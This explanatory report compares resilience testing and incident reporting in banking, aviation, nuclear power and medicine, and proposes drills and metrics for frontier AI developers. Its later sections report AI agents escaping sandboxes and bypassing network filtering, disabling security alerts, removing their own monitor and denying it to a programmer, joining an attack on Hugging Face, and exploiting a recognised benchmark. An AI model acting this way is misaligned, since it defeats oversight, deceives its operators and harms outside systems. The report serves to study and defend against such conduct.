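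The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers report within four weeks of its end and review the attack with the defenders within ten weeks of its end, according to DORA TLPT's online guide *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*. The exercise therefore takes several months, even without the preparation. Selected firms have until January 17, 2028 to complete their first test, according to DORA TLPT's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 · Article 26*.

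Some firms may use their own staff as testers, but they must hire outsiders for every third test. Banks that the European Central Bank classes as significant must always use outsiders, as FMA's *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, explains. At the end, the authority attests that the firm carried out the test properly, but does not certify that the firm is secure.

### The same weaknesses every year

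British regulators publish what the CBEST testers found without naming the banks. The testers succeeded with 469 tactics in 13 assessments in 2025, an average of 36 per assessment, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025). Many of the weaknesses were basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, help desks did not check who was calling, and firms had not installed security updates or had given people more access than they needed.

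The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) also lists passwords stored in plain text, excessive access, systems without current updates, and poor separation between the networks where firms develop software and those where they run it. *Regulators publish 2023 cyber findings* (Radmore, 2023) reports that the 2023 round found weaknesses in the same broad areas.

The 2024 findings also show the value of testing a firm's response as well as its defences. Some firms detected the testers but could not contain them. Some also lacked suitable emergency communication channels, so an attacker already inside the network could have watched staff coordinate their response.

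Regulators publish the common findings so that untested firms can fix the same faults, but the faults keep recurring, which suggests that publication alone has not been enough. The results do not prove that banks ignore what their own tests reveal, because the group of tested firms changes from year to year and the regulators do not publish repeat results for the same firm. The Bank of England attributes the recurrence to quick repairs that often leave the underlying cause in place, such as poor records of which systems a firm owns.

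Firms may also judge themselves generously. In 2025, most rated the day-to-day gathering and use of threat intelligence as the strongest part of their threat intelligence work, and average scores exceeded the firms' own targets. A year earlier, the regulators had called the same work a weakness. The difference could reflect real improvement, a different group of firms or lenient self-scoring.

A security specialist quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and recommends continuous automated testing alongside them. A bank may change its systems many times before its next test. Automated checks would find an outdated server sooner, but they would not show whether an attacker could talk a help desk into resetting a password. The regulators' concern is that testers may become too familiar with a bank, so they encourage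 banks to change testing companies between assessments and will question those that do not.

### How much banks should know in advance

When a test has consequences for a bank, the bank has a reason to prepare for the test instead of the real danger. People have argued about this most sharply over the Fed's capital test, because the result can determine how much a bank may pay its shareholders.

The Fed has long published its scenarios and a description of its models, but not every detail of them. In December 2024, bank trade associations sued, objecting that the models and scenarios helped set banks' legal requirements even though banks could not fully examine or comment on them. On October 24, 2025, the Fed proposed to publish the models and to seek comment on scenarios and important model changes, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

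The Fed's board approved the reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The trade associations dropped their lawsuit on December 3 (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the changes as necessary for due process and public accountability (Federal Reserve, 2025). A faulty secret model could force a bank to hold billions of dollars more than it needs, or let it hold too little, and outsiders would struggle to show why. Public comment can also improve the rules. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports that two provisions in the final framework came from comments.

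Barr cast the only vote against. His best evidence comes from the late 2010s, when banks knew less about the models than they do now. Some bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and buying them cut some banks' projected losses in the test by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, however, the hedges wouldn't have given the banks lasting protection, because the banks would have had to keep renewing them at rapidly rising prices.

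Supervisors eventually dealt with the macro hedges, so they can sometimes detect gaming. Keeping some details secret did not prevent gaming, but full publication should still make it easier, because a bank can look for assets whose risks the models underestimate. Barr expects several banks to find the same assets, which could expose the whole system to the same mistake.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, also predicts a "one-way ratchet" in which banks object to models that overstate their losses but not to those that understate them, so each round of comments may weaken the test a little. He calculated that changes to three of the models would have raised banks' projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase,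 but Barr doubts that the offset will last because that model relies partly on banks' own estimates.

The Fed proposed its 2026 scenario in October 2025 and finalised a similar one in February, but the test measured each bank's position at the end of December. Banks therefore had about two months to adjust their balance sheets to the draft scenario. The 2026 result did not change their buffers, so the 2027 test should be the first under the new system in which such adjustments could save them money.

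Under another reform, from 2028 the Fed will average a bank's two most recent results to reduce volatility, according to Bao's Chinese-language news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. If a bank's projected fall in capital grew from three points to five, its buffer would at first be based on four. The Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Steadier requirements make planning easier for banks, but if a bank becomes much riskier, its requirement will take an extra year to fully reflect the change.

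One of the reforms makes preparation harder. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss, so a hedge against only one would be of limited use.

Barr's alternative is to stop using the test to set capital requirements. Fixed rules would determine the buffers, and the Fed could then keep its models private, change them quickly and try several scenarios. But requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely. Bao reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, also wants the test to become a flexible tool for finding weaknesses.

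A bank can pass a test of one danger while exposed to another, so there is a strong case for using several scenarios. Interest rates fell in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rates rose and its bonds lost value, and a test with falling rates would not have revealed that problem. While Barr led supervision, the Fed tried additional scenarios, including one that combined weak growth with high inflation, but these did not directly affect capital requirements.

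Penetration tests avoid part of the conflict between secrecy and accountability. The rules are public and a few people at the bank know the plan, but the staff being tested do not. The bank can therefore object to an unfair procedure without telling its security team when the attack will come.

### Evidence that testing changes banks

The 2009 test is the clearest evidence that a stress test can change what banks do. It found that ten firms needed more capital, and they had to raise it by a deadline.

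The later evidence is harder to interpret. Barr points out that large banks' capital ratios have risen from roughly 5% to at least 12% since the financial crisis, and says the tests contributed directly. But governments also tightened ordinary capital rules after the crisis, and the comparison does not separate the effect of those rules from that of the tests. According to the Fed's historical figures, most of the increase came in the first few years, and the combined ratio has stayed at a similar level for about a decade. The tests may have helped keep it there.

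Barr also says banks have become better at measuring and managing their risks. He has been responsible for the tests, so his opinion is informed but not independent. He fears that a predictable test will reverse the improvement, because banks could copy the Fed's models instead of maintaining their own good ones. He points to a precedent from before the crisis, when supervisors tested the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with a formula that failed to keep up with their growing risks.

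Banks pay attention to the results. Bao reports that they announced record payments to shareholders after all of them passed in 2026. They may have had more capital than they needed, or the good result may have made them too confident. The test cannot show which, because it measures their strength only against the Fed's hypothetical recession.

### Resident examiners

Supervisors can also monitor large American banks between tests. The Fed and two other federal regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), place teams of examiners in the banks they oversee. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who wants a similar system for AI companies, describes their work in the newspaper *Al Bayan*. The examiners meet staff and managers, read internal documents and follow daily operations. Their main task is to judge whether the bank's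 leaders manage risk well, not just whether the paperwork is complete. If they find a serious weakness, they can require the bank to correct it.

This continuous access complements the tests. An examiner might notice that a bank has postponed the repairs it promised after a simulated attack, or that its lending has changed since the Fed collected its data. Examiners can also ask managers for the reasons behind a decision, which a capital model does not include.

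Examiners who spend years at one bank may come to see its problems as its managers do. For this reason, the OCC limits lead examiners to five years at the same bank. A shorter limit would bring in a fresh view more often, but new examiners need time to learn how a complex bank works.

Supervisors may also see a danger and fail to act. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had identified serious weaknesses before it collapsed, but a Fed review led by Barr found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. They needed to escalate their concerns sooner and set deadlines with consequences, and more access to the bank would not have solved that problem.

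Supervisors also need enough staff. The Fed planned to cut the staff of its supervision division by 30% by the end of 2026, according to RegReport's *Fed’s Barr warns of ‘real dangers’ from weakened bank supervision* (2025). Barr warned that the cuts would make supervisors slower and less forceful, and said the Fed had taken nearly a decade after the financial crisis to build the capacity it was now losing.

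## Reports and drills in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Banks report incidents to the supervisors who can penalise them. Under the best-known reporting system in American aviation, pilots who make a mistake can instead report it to the space agency NASA, which has no power over their licences.

### A pilot's report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). The crew told United, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

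The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in May 1975 and had received no reports after six months, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The pilots' union objected to reports going to the FAA, which can suspend a pilot's licence, and proposed NASA instead. The two agencies signed an agreement on August 15, 1975, according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA funds and NASA runs, opened the following April. The failure of the FAA's programme suggests that people care who receives their reports. But the FAA's deputy administrator also insisted on strong immunity for those who reported, so the change of recipient may not fully explain ASRS's later success.

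NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends in a form online or by post. The top part, called the ID strip, identifies the sender.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience screen the report within five working days.
3. If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation able to correct it.
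4. Analysts combine reports of the same event and select some for detailed study. They may phone the sender with questions.
5. NASA returns the ID strip as proof that the sender filed a report, and removes all identifying data from its own records.
6. For reports that received detailed study, NASA adds an anonymous record to a public database and destroys the originals.

In 2023, NASA sent an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. NASA could not order the airport to change them, but the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake a closed area for an active one.

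The system received 2,068,784 reports between April 1976 and December 2023, rising from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023. Over the system's history, NASA has issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Other reports contribute to the database, a monthly newsletter and research. The totals don't measure how dangerous flying is, because people choose whether to report and the promise of protection encourages them to.

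That protection has limits. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

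The words "should have known" would also be useful in AI laws such as California's, whose reporting deadline depends on when a developer "discovers" an incident.

### Hours to notify the nuclear regulator

Operators of American nuclear plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of certain events within one, four or eight hours. The table gives examples from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*.

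| Time allowed | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator declares an emergency, or uses its emergency authority to depart from the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence) |
| 4 hours | The technical specifications require a shutdown; the protection system activates while the reactor is running; the operator plans a news release, or tells another government agency, about an event affecting health, safety or the environment |
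| 8 hours | The plant's safety barriers are seriously degraded; a fault could have stopped a vital safety function from working; the plant loses much of its ability to assess an emergency |

Most of these events concern the condition of the plant, so reporting doesn't depend on an injury. The rule on faults that could have stopped a safety function makes some near misses reportable. It sensibly excludes the failure of one component if a working backup was available. A similar rule for AI would probably have covered the July 5 takeover of OpenAI's package software, which threatened the barrier between its agents and the internet.

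The four-hour rule on telling other agencies would also be useful for AI. If an American regulator had such a rule, OpenAI would have had to tell American officials about the Medicare breach when it told Australia's government.

Operators can call before they understand what has happened. During the event, they must immediately report any worsening, the results of their assessments, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". Under the three state AI laws, updates are optional.

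A broad reporting duty can be narrowed later. The NRC's *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) reduced or removed the requirements to report events with little or no safety significance, but kept them for events on which the NRC might need to act.

### Emergency exercises every two years

Nuclear plants must also practise for emergencies. The federal rule, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, requires plants and state and local authorities to test their emergency plans every two years. The NRC evaluates the plant's operator. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the authorities and sends its findings to the NRC within 90 days for use in licensing decisions, according to HSToday's *FEMA to Assess Pennsylvania’s Emergency Response Readiness in Nuclear Exercise*.

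The exercise has no overall pass mark. The NRC must have "reasonable assurance" that the operator and the authorities can protect the public, and that the emergency staff have kept their key skills. If the exercise does not provide this, another must be held. Some tasks have exact targets. For example, the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), a procedure for its inspectors, sets a target of 15 minutes for the plant to notify outside authorities after declaring an emergency.

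Inspectors also judge whether the operator can find its own mistakes. They don't disclose the weaknesses they noticed until the operator has finished its review and its senior managers have seen the conclusions. They then compare their findings with the operator's, and a weakness that the operator missed may count against it. This would be a useful test for AI developers, given the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach.

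Inspectors also check whether old weaknesses have returned. Under the procedure, neither one repeated mistake nor one success, perhaps by a particularly well-drilled team, proves whether a repair worked.

The NRC's rules are meant to stop staff from rehearsing for a predictable test. Over eight years, a plant's exercises must include an attack on the site, a rapidly worsening emergency, and an event with little or no release of radiation, so staff cannot assume every exercise will end in a major release. If an operator reuses a scenario the same staff have recently practised, the NRC may require another exercise.

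In June 2026, an exercise for the Beaver Valley plant tested how Ohio and Columbiana County would respond to an attack that released radioactive material. Greier (2026) reports in *County shows preparedness for power station disaster* that 25 evaluators checked 85 targets among 275 participants and found no problems. This is good evidence that people knew their tasks, but weaker evidence that they could perform them all at once and without warning, because the organisers spread the activities over three days, with the reception centre on Monday and the shelter on Wednesday.

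The NRC also runs "force-on-force" exercises, in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. In February 2026, its staff proposed to stop labelling the results "effective" or "ineffective", arguing that the labels encourage a win-or-lose mentality. The staff also proposed letting operators write the scenarios, subject to the NRC's approval. Operators might be more open about weaknesses without the labels, but outsiders would find it harder to tell when a plant had done badly.

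A related proposal would cut routine inspections at a typical reactor by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). In July, the NRC (2026) proposed more flexible emergency planning for all reactor types. AI regulators who want to copy the nuclear system should therefore look at the reasons for these changes as well as the existing rules.

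### Inspection by other nuclear companies

The nuclear industry also has its own inspectors. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to review how a plant operates. These reviewers may notice poor habits that break no rule, and a plant's managers cannot easily dismiss criticism from people who do the same work.

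The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. However, the institute works alongside a regulator with legal powers, the NRC, so its record is not evidence that an industry can regulate itself without one. The NRC and the institute have an agreement on how their staff should work when both attend an exercise.

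The nearest equivalent in AI is the information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum. Peer review would go much further, because a developer would have to let people from rival companies examine its procedures and possibly its unreleased models. Former employees or independent specialists could do some of the reviewing, although they would know less about current systems.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

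American manufacturers must report adverse drug reactions and device malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the agency's central database because the law requires them to. But manufacturers can report only the harm they know about, and they often depend on a doctor to recognise that a medicine or device caused a problem and to tell someone.

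A systematic review led by Hazell combined 37 studies of under-reporting from 12 countries. The studies compared the number of adverse drug reactions that people reported on their own initiative with the number expected from monitoring in hospitals or general practices. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*.

Doctors don't always report severe reactions either. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin detach. Only 4% of the 674 episodes it counted over six years reached the national monitoring programme. A study at one Australian centre found reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Among 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the figure was 47.5%. The rates vary widely, but these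 small studies do not show that reporting has improved nationally.

Under-reporting makes trends hard to interpret. The number of serious reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, while prescriptions grew much more slowly. Medicines may have caused more harm, or doctors may have reported more of it. If the share of reactions reported rose from 6% to 12%, reports would double with no change in the number of reactions.

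Reports can also be misleading. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites cases in which drug companies reported reactions but disguised what they were. An AI developer could similarly describe a model's deception as a software fault, so a regulator needs to check the content of reports as well as count them.

AI developers have an advantage over drug companies because they hold transcripts of what their own agents did. A regulator could use these to measure under-reporting directly. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method for two eye medicines, comparing the reactions reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with those an active study found per 10,000 doses used.

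Suppose an AI developer reports two incidents per million agent runs, and independent reviewers find three in a random sample of 100,000 runs. The reviewers' rate is 30 per million, which suggests that about 93% of incidents go unreported. An estimate from three cases would be very rough, and a sample could easily miss a rare catastrophe. But the reviewers might find a common fault that the developer was overlooking. The method would not work for open-weight models running on other people's computers.

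### Design choices that recur

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory systems usually cover severe harm and require companies to identify themselves to a regulator. Systems for near misses are more often voluntary. Agencies without regulatory powers generally run the systems meant for learning, as NASA does. The NRC's eight-hour rule shows that near-miss reporting can be mandatory if the regulator defines the events precisely.

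Industries also tend to have several reporting channels, because different people see different problems. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. But too many channels create confusion. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. One solution is a shared channel like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which accepts reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then sends each to the right agency.

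Vague definitions help companies avoid reporting. American rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, and some companies denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One of them later recalled cars for the problems the regulator had identified.

Legal protection can make people more willing to report incidents. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court, though what they would actually do may differ. Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to keep fewer records, which makes their reports less useful.

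Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting reduces harm. When American states required companies to report cybersecurity breaches to attorneys general, complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. Wei and Heim's comparison of nine industries is weaker evidence, because they deliberately chose industries with established reporting systems and did not weigh the costs against the benefits. Their findings show which choices are common, but not how much safer those choices made each industry.

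### Limits of the comparison with AI

Many aviation hazards are easier to correct than faults in an AI model. Once Los Angeles airport moves a confusing marking, every pilot sees the new one. A model may misbehave in only a small fraction of runs, so investigators may struggle to reproduce the fault or confirm they have removed it. Wei and Heim note that developers cannot easily fix such problems in the model itself. Developers can correct faults around the model, such as a wrongly connected sandbox, much as an airport corrects a marking. Poor isolation, one such fault, contributed to several of the incidents of 2026.

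People also understand AI failures less well. A nuclear operator must report within eight hours if its plant enters an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly reduces safety. The rule works because engineers have already analysed how the plant should behave in many kinds of accident. Nobody has a comparable analysis of a frontier model, so a similar rule might cover much of what a new model does. Researchers have not agreed on how to classify AI incidents or investigate their causes, which makes it harder to compare different companies' reports.

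Anonymity would be much harder to provide in frontier AI than in aviation. NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year from people across the aviation industry, so a report without a name could have come from many of them. There are only a handful of large frontier developers, so the details of an anonymous report could still identify its source. California may face this problem when it prepares its first anonymised annual report.

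AI workers also need a different kind of protection. The ASRS protects individuals from a regulator that can suspend their licences. AI engineers have no such licence, but they could lose their jobs, and an employer might recognise which small team had seen an incident. Unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Mandatory reports from companies, like those to the NRC, do not depend on anonymity, so the small number of developers is much less of an obstacle.

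## What a resilience test of an AI developer would involve

Nuclear plants must hold emergency exercises every two years, but frontier AI developers face no comparable requirement. Federal agencies recommend drills, and some developers hold exercises in private. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU AI Act expressly requires developers to practise for an incident.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but lets them choose the method. A developer that published a promise to run regular drills and then skipped them could face a fine. The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing, or red-teaming, of the most capable models, but this tests the model and not the staff who would have to stop it.

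There is no federal requirement either. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on early access to new models is voluntary, and agencies cannot use it to make developers clear models with the government first, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

### Federal advice and private exercises

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA contains most of the elements of a resilience test. Besides drills, it includes a system for scoring incident severity and a risk assessment that senior leaders must accept before a training run or evaluation starts, according to National Law Review. Under the guidance, developers should automatically shut down the agents involved in an incident and pause similar ones. They should also have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or is tampered with, according to The Vanguard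 USA.

Before restarting, a developer should rebuild its systems from versions it knows are clean, then check that its monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. It should also confirm that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect these voluntary practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If so, a developer that is sued might have to explain why it had never held a drill.

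NIST may hold tabletop exercises itself through a forum it is planning, but it has set no deadlines. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, where participants discussed exercises about failures of AI agents. They warned that such failures may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports. According to ExecutiveGov, they also said that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services.

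Some developers have already practised with the government. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two discussion exercises, the second of which tested a draft playbook for AI security incidents. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon joined the FBI and NSA in one exercise, according to Cisco, which also took part. The exercises mainly covered how companies and agencies would share information and work together, so they are weak evidence that a developer could stop its own agents.

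Developers' private exercises seem to focus on politics. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies working through the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. They mainly plan how to educate members of Congress quickly. OpenAI said its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios", and Anthropic declined to comment. The exercises suggest executives take the danger seriously, but a plan for briefing Congress would not help on-call staff decide whether to stop a training run.

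### Proposals for supervised tests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants independent experts to have permanent offices inside AI companies. According to Hughes, Amodei has promised outside experts entry badges, computers and almost complete access, so they can watch Anthropic's systems at work instead of only testing models before release. Amodei also wants governments to make such arrangements official, and cites bank supervision as a precedent.

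Hughes wants a public regulator to base supervisors at each frontier developer from the early stages of designing a model, where they would oversee "stress tests". The scenarios would involve AI systems that had gained control of power grids, payment systems or transport. The company would not see the scenarios in advance, and would have to prove that its employees could manually override the AI systems or shut them down.

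The Federal Reserve publishes its own scenarios, although Hughes says it keeps them secret so that banks cannot rehearse. The simulated attacks on banks are a better precedent because they take staff by surprise.

A developer could not carry out all of Hughes's test alone. It might stop its models, but the grid operator would also have to take part because the operator controls the equipment needed to restore power. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, an opinion article about federal cybersecurity, recommends joint exercises for similar reasons. In one of its examples, an analyst spots an intruder but doesn't know who can approve disabling the stolen account, and the warning to a federal partner lacks the evidence the partner needs to act.

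Amodei's proposal would be quicker to start, since a company can invite experts without waiting for a law. But the company can also restrict what they see or ask them to leave. Hughes has a related objection to the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would make the largest developers hire their own federally approved evaluators. He compares these evaluators to the credit rating agencies, whose conflicts of interest damaged their credibility before the 2008 financial crisis. He would also move lead inspectors to a different AI company every three years, sooner than the five-year limit for lead examiners at American banks.

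### What a test could measure

An escape at OpenAI on September 20, 2026 is a useful guide to what a drill should measure. An agent in training that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, from Mediafax. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether it was supposed to stop. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the review began.

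OpenAI had tightened its procedures after the Hugging Face breach. In its technical report on that breach, OpenAI says when a severe alert reaches its safety, security and research teams, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If that rule covered the September alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

A tabletop exercise might have revealed that staff would be unsure what to do, but only a live trial could have shown that the automatic shutdown didn't work. A test should therefore combine both and record four things:

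| What to measure | From | Until | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An agent's first step outside its limits | A person or system able to stop it receives the alert | About 18 minutes until a person began reviewing the September escape |
| Stopping | Receipt of the alert | Every agent involved has lost the ability to act | About two and a half hours in September |
| Notification | The developer has reason to think it has affected an outsider | Someone there who can act has read the warning | At least 29 days for the Medicare portal, then almost 36 hours in a mailbox |
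| Restart | The agents have stopped | The developer has checked its repairs and resumes work | Two days after OpenAI took its compromised package software offline on July 5, but agents were online again a day later |

Live tests can reveal large differences in how well organisations detect attacks. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks on two critical infrastructure operators that had requested them. At one, the testers took over several workstations and spread to other systems without the security team noticing. The other operator's security team caught the first attempt to break in.

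An AI developer should also test what happens when a monitor fails. On October 3, an OpenAI agent that had instructions not to send workplace chat messages switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another removed its own monitor while copying code and told the programmer it had not, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had not worked out why. A tester could disconnect a monitor from a harmless task without telling staff and measure how long it takes anyone to notice.

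**Stopping.** Advanced AI systems run on many computers, so no single switch can turn them off, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains. OpenAI is developing tools to halt every evaluation of a particular type, and a system that would end an evaluation if on-call staff did not respond. Testers should check that these measures stop all the agents involved and cancel any passwords or other credentials those agents have obtained. Otherwise, a program that an agent had started on an outside server could keep running.

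The drill should also find out who has the authority to stop the agents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends that every organisation name its decision-makers in advance. Because finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, it also recommends a short-term containment plan for every system before anyone uses it. The plan should cover what to do with the system during the investigation.

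Testers could check how well the developer notifies victims by asking it to reach a real contact at a cooperating company outside office hours and give that person enough detail to find the affected system. An email is not enough if nobody reads it, as the Australian case showed. Testers should also try a scenario with many victims, because a team that can handle one may struggle with 40. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations that its agents bypassed their security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems.

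Restarting quickly after an incident is not necessarily a good result. After OpenAI repaired its package software in early July, its agents reached the internet through a different flaw, so replaying the original attack would not have revealed the remaining danger. The September escape followed further security upgrades, which *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes as insufficient. OpenAI then said it would keep its most capable models paused until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for other weaknesses. It also decided not to resume training the model involved in the escape.

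### A drill with 500 agents

Suppose a drill simulates 500 agents escaping from a sandbox, each taking 10 actions a minute, such as running a command or contacting a server. The developer needs eight minutes to detect the escape, seven to decide what to do and five to stop the agents. In those 20 minutes, 500 real agents would have taken 100,000 actions.

The numbers are invented, but the scale is plausible. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the company counted "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

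To judge whether 20 minutes is good enough, the developer needs an impact tolerance, the most harm it is prepared to risk before it regains control. Suppose it estimates that one action in 5,000 would alter an outsider's system and that its staff could trace and help repair at most five such changes a day. Its tolerance is then 5 × 5,000 = 25,000 actions, which 500 agents would reach in five minutes. The drill's 100,000 actions would alter about 20 systems, four times the limit.

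Quicker decisions alone would not be enough, because detection takes eight minutes. The developer could improve its monitor to detect the escape in three minutes and let software stop the agents within another minute. The agents would then take 20,000 actions. Or it could limit the agents to a combined 1,000 actions a minute. The original 20-minute response would then allow 20,000 actions, but the limit would also slow the agents' ordinary work.

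A limit on actions is more useful than a time limit, because the danger grows with the number of agents. Without the speed limit, 2,000 agents would reach 25,000 actions in 75 seconds. Under a 30-minute rule like OpenAI's, 500 agents could take 150,000 actions before anyone had to stop them, even if detection were instant.

Counting actions is a poor way to measure harm when a single action can do a lot of it. In Anthropic's tests, a model published one malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it. Copying a frontier model's weights to an outside server could do more harm. The tolerance for such actions should be zero, and testers should check whether the developer's controls prevent them, because even a fast response could come too late.

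### What passing would prove

A developer that fixes these faults and then passes ten drills in a row could still have a high failure rate. If it failed 26% of drills on average, it would have about a 5% chance (0.74^10) of passing ten independent drills. Ten passes therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Lowering that upper limit to 5% would take 59 passes without a failure, or almost five years at one drill a month. Lowering it to 1% would take 299. That many drills would be impractical with senior staff, but if an automatic shutdown takes five minutes to test, a developer could run 299 trials in about 25 hours. Testers could therefore check the technical controls hundreds of times and reserve the slower drills for decisions that people must make.

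This calculation assumes that the drills are independent and typical of real incidents. Ten repetitions of one scenario with the same staff would provide much less evidence. The developer may also change its models, monitors or staff between drills, so old results can become irrelevant.

The choice of scenario can matter more than the number of passes. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks and ran ten trials. The monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in all ten trials, and caught only eight every time. If a tester had chosen only those eight and run each ten times, the monitoring would have passed 80 times out of 80. The same formula would put the failure rate below 4%, even though the monitoring always missed half of the full set. A supervisor should therefore choose the scenarios, or at least draw them at random from a large and varied collection.

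A failed drill can be more useful than many successful ones because it may reveal a specific fault to repair. The developer should then repeat the drill and try variations, so that it doesn't learn to handle only one scenario.

### Problems with testing AI developers

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If it behaves better than usual to deceive a safety inspector, its developer's controls will seem better than they are. In September, OpenAI's agent guessed that its task came from BrowseComp, a public test of web research, and searched that test's questions for the answer. This shows that an agent can recognise and exploit a test, but not that it would behave well to deceive an inspector.

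Testers can avoid much of this problem by replacing the model with a simple scripted program. The program could copy the pattern of a past escape, and it would not behave differently because it was being tested. Staff would still have to notice the alert and stop the program. But a script only follows the steps it was given, so testers would also need some trials with real models to see whether they find new ways around a control. In those trials, testers should rely on tamper-resistant logs rather than the agents' own accounts.

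On-call staff will probably respond faster than usual if they know when a drill will start, so only a small control group should know the time, as in simulated attacks on banks.

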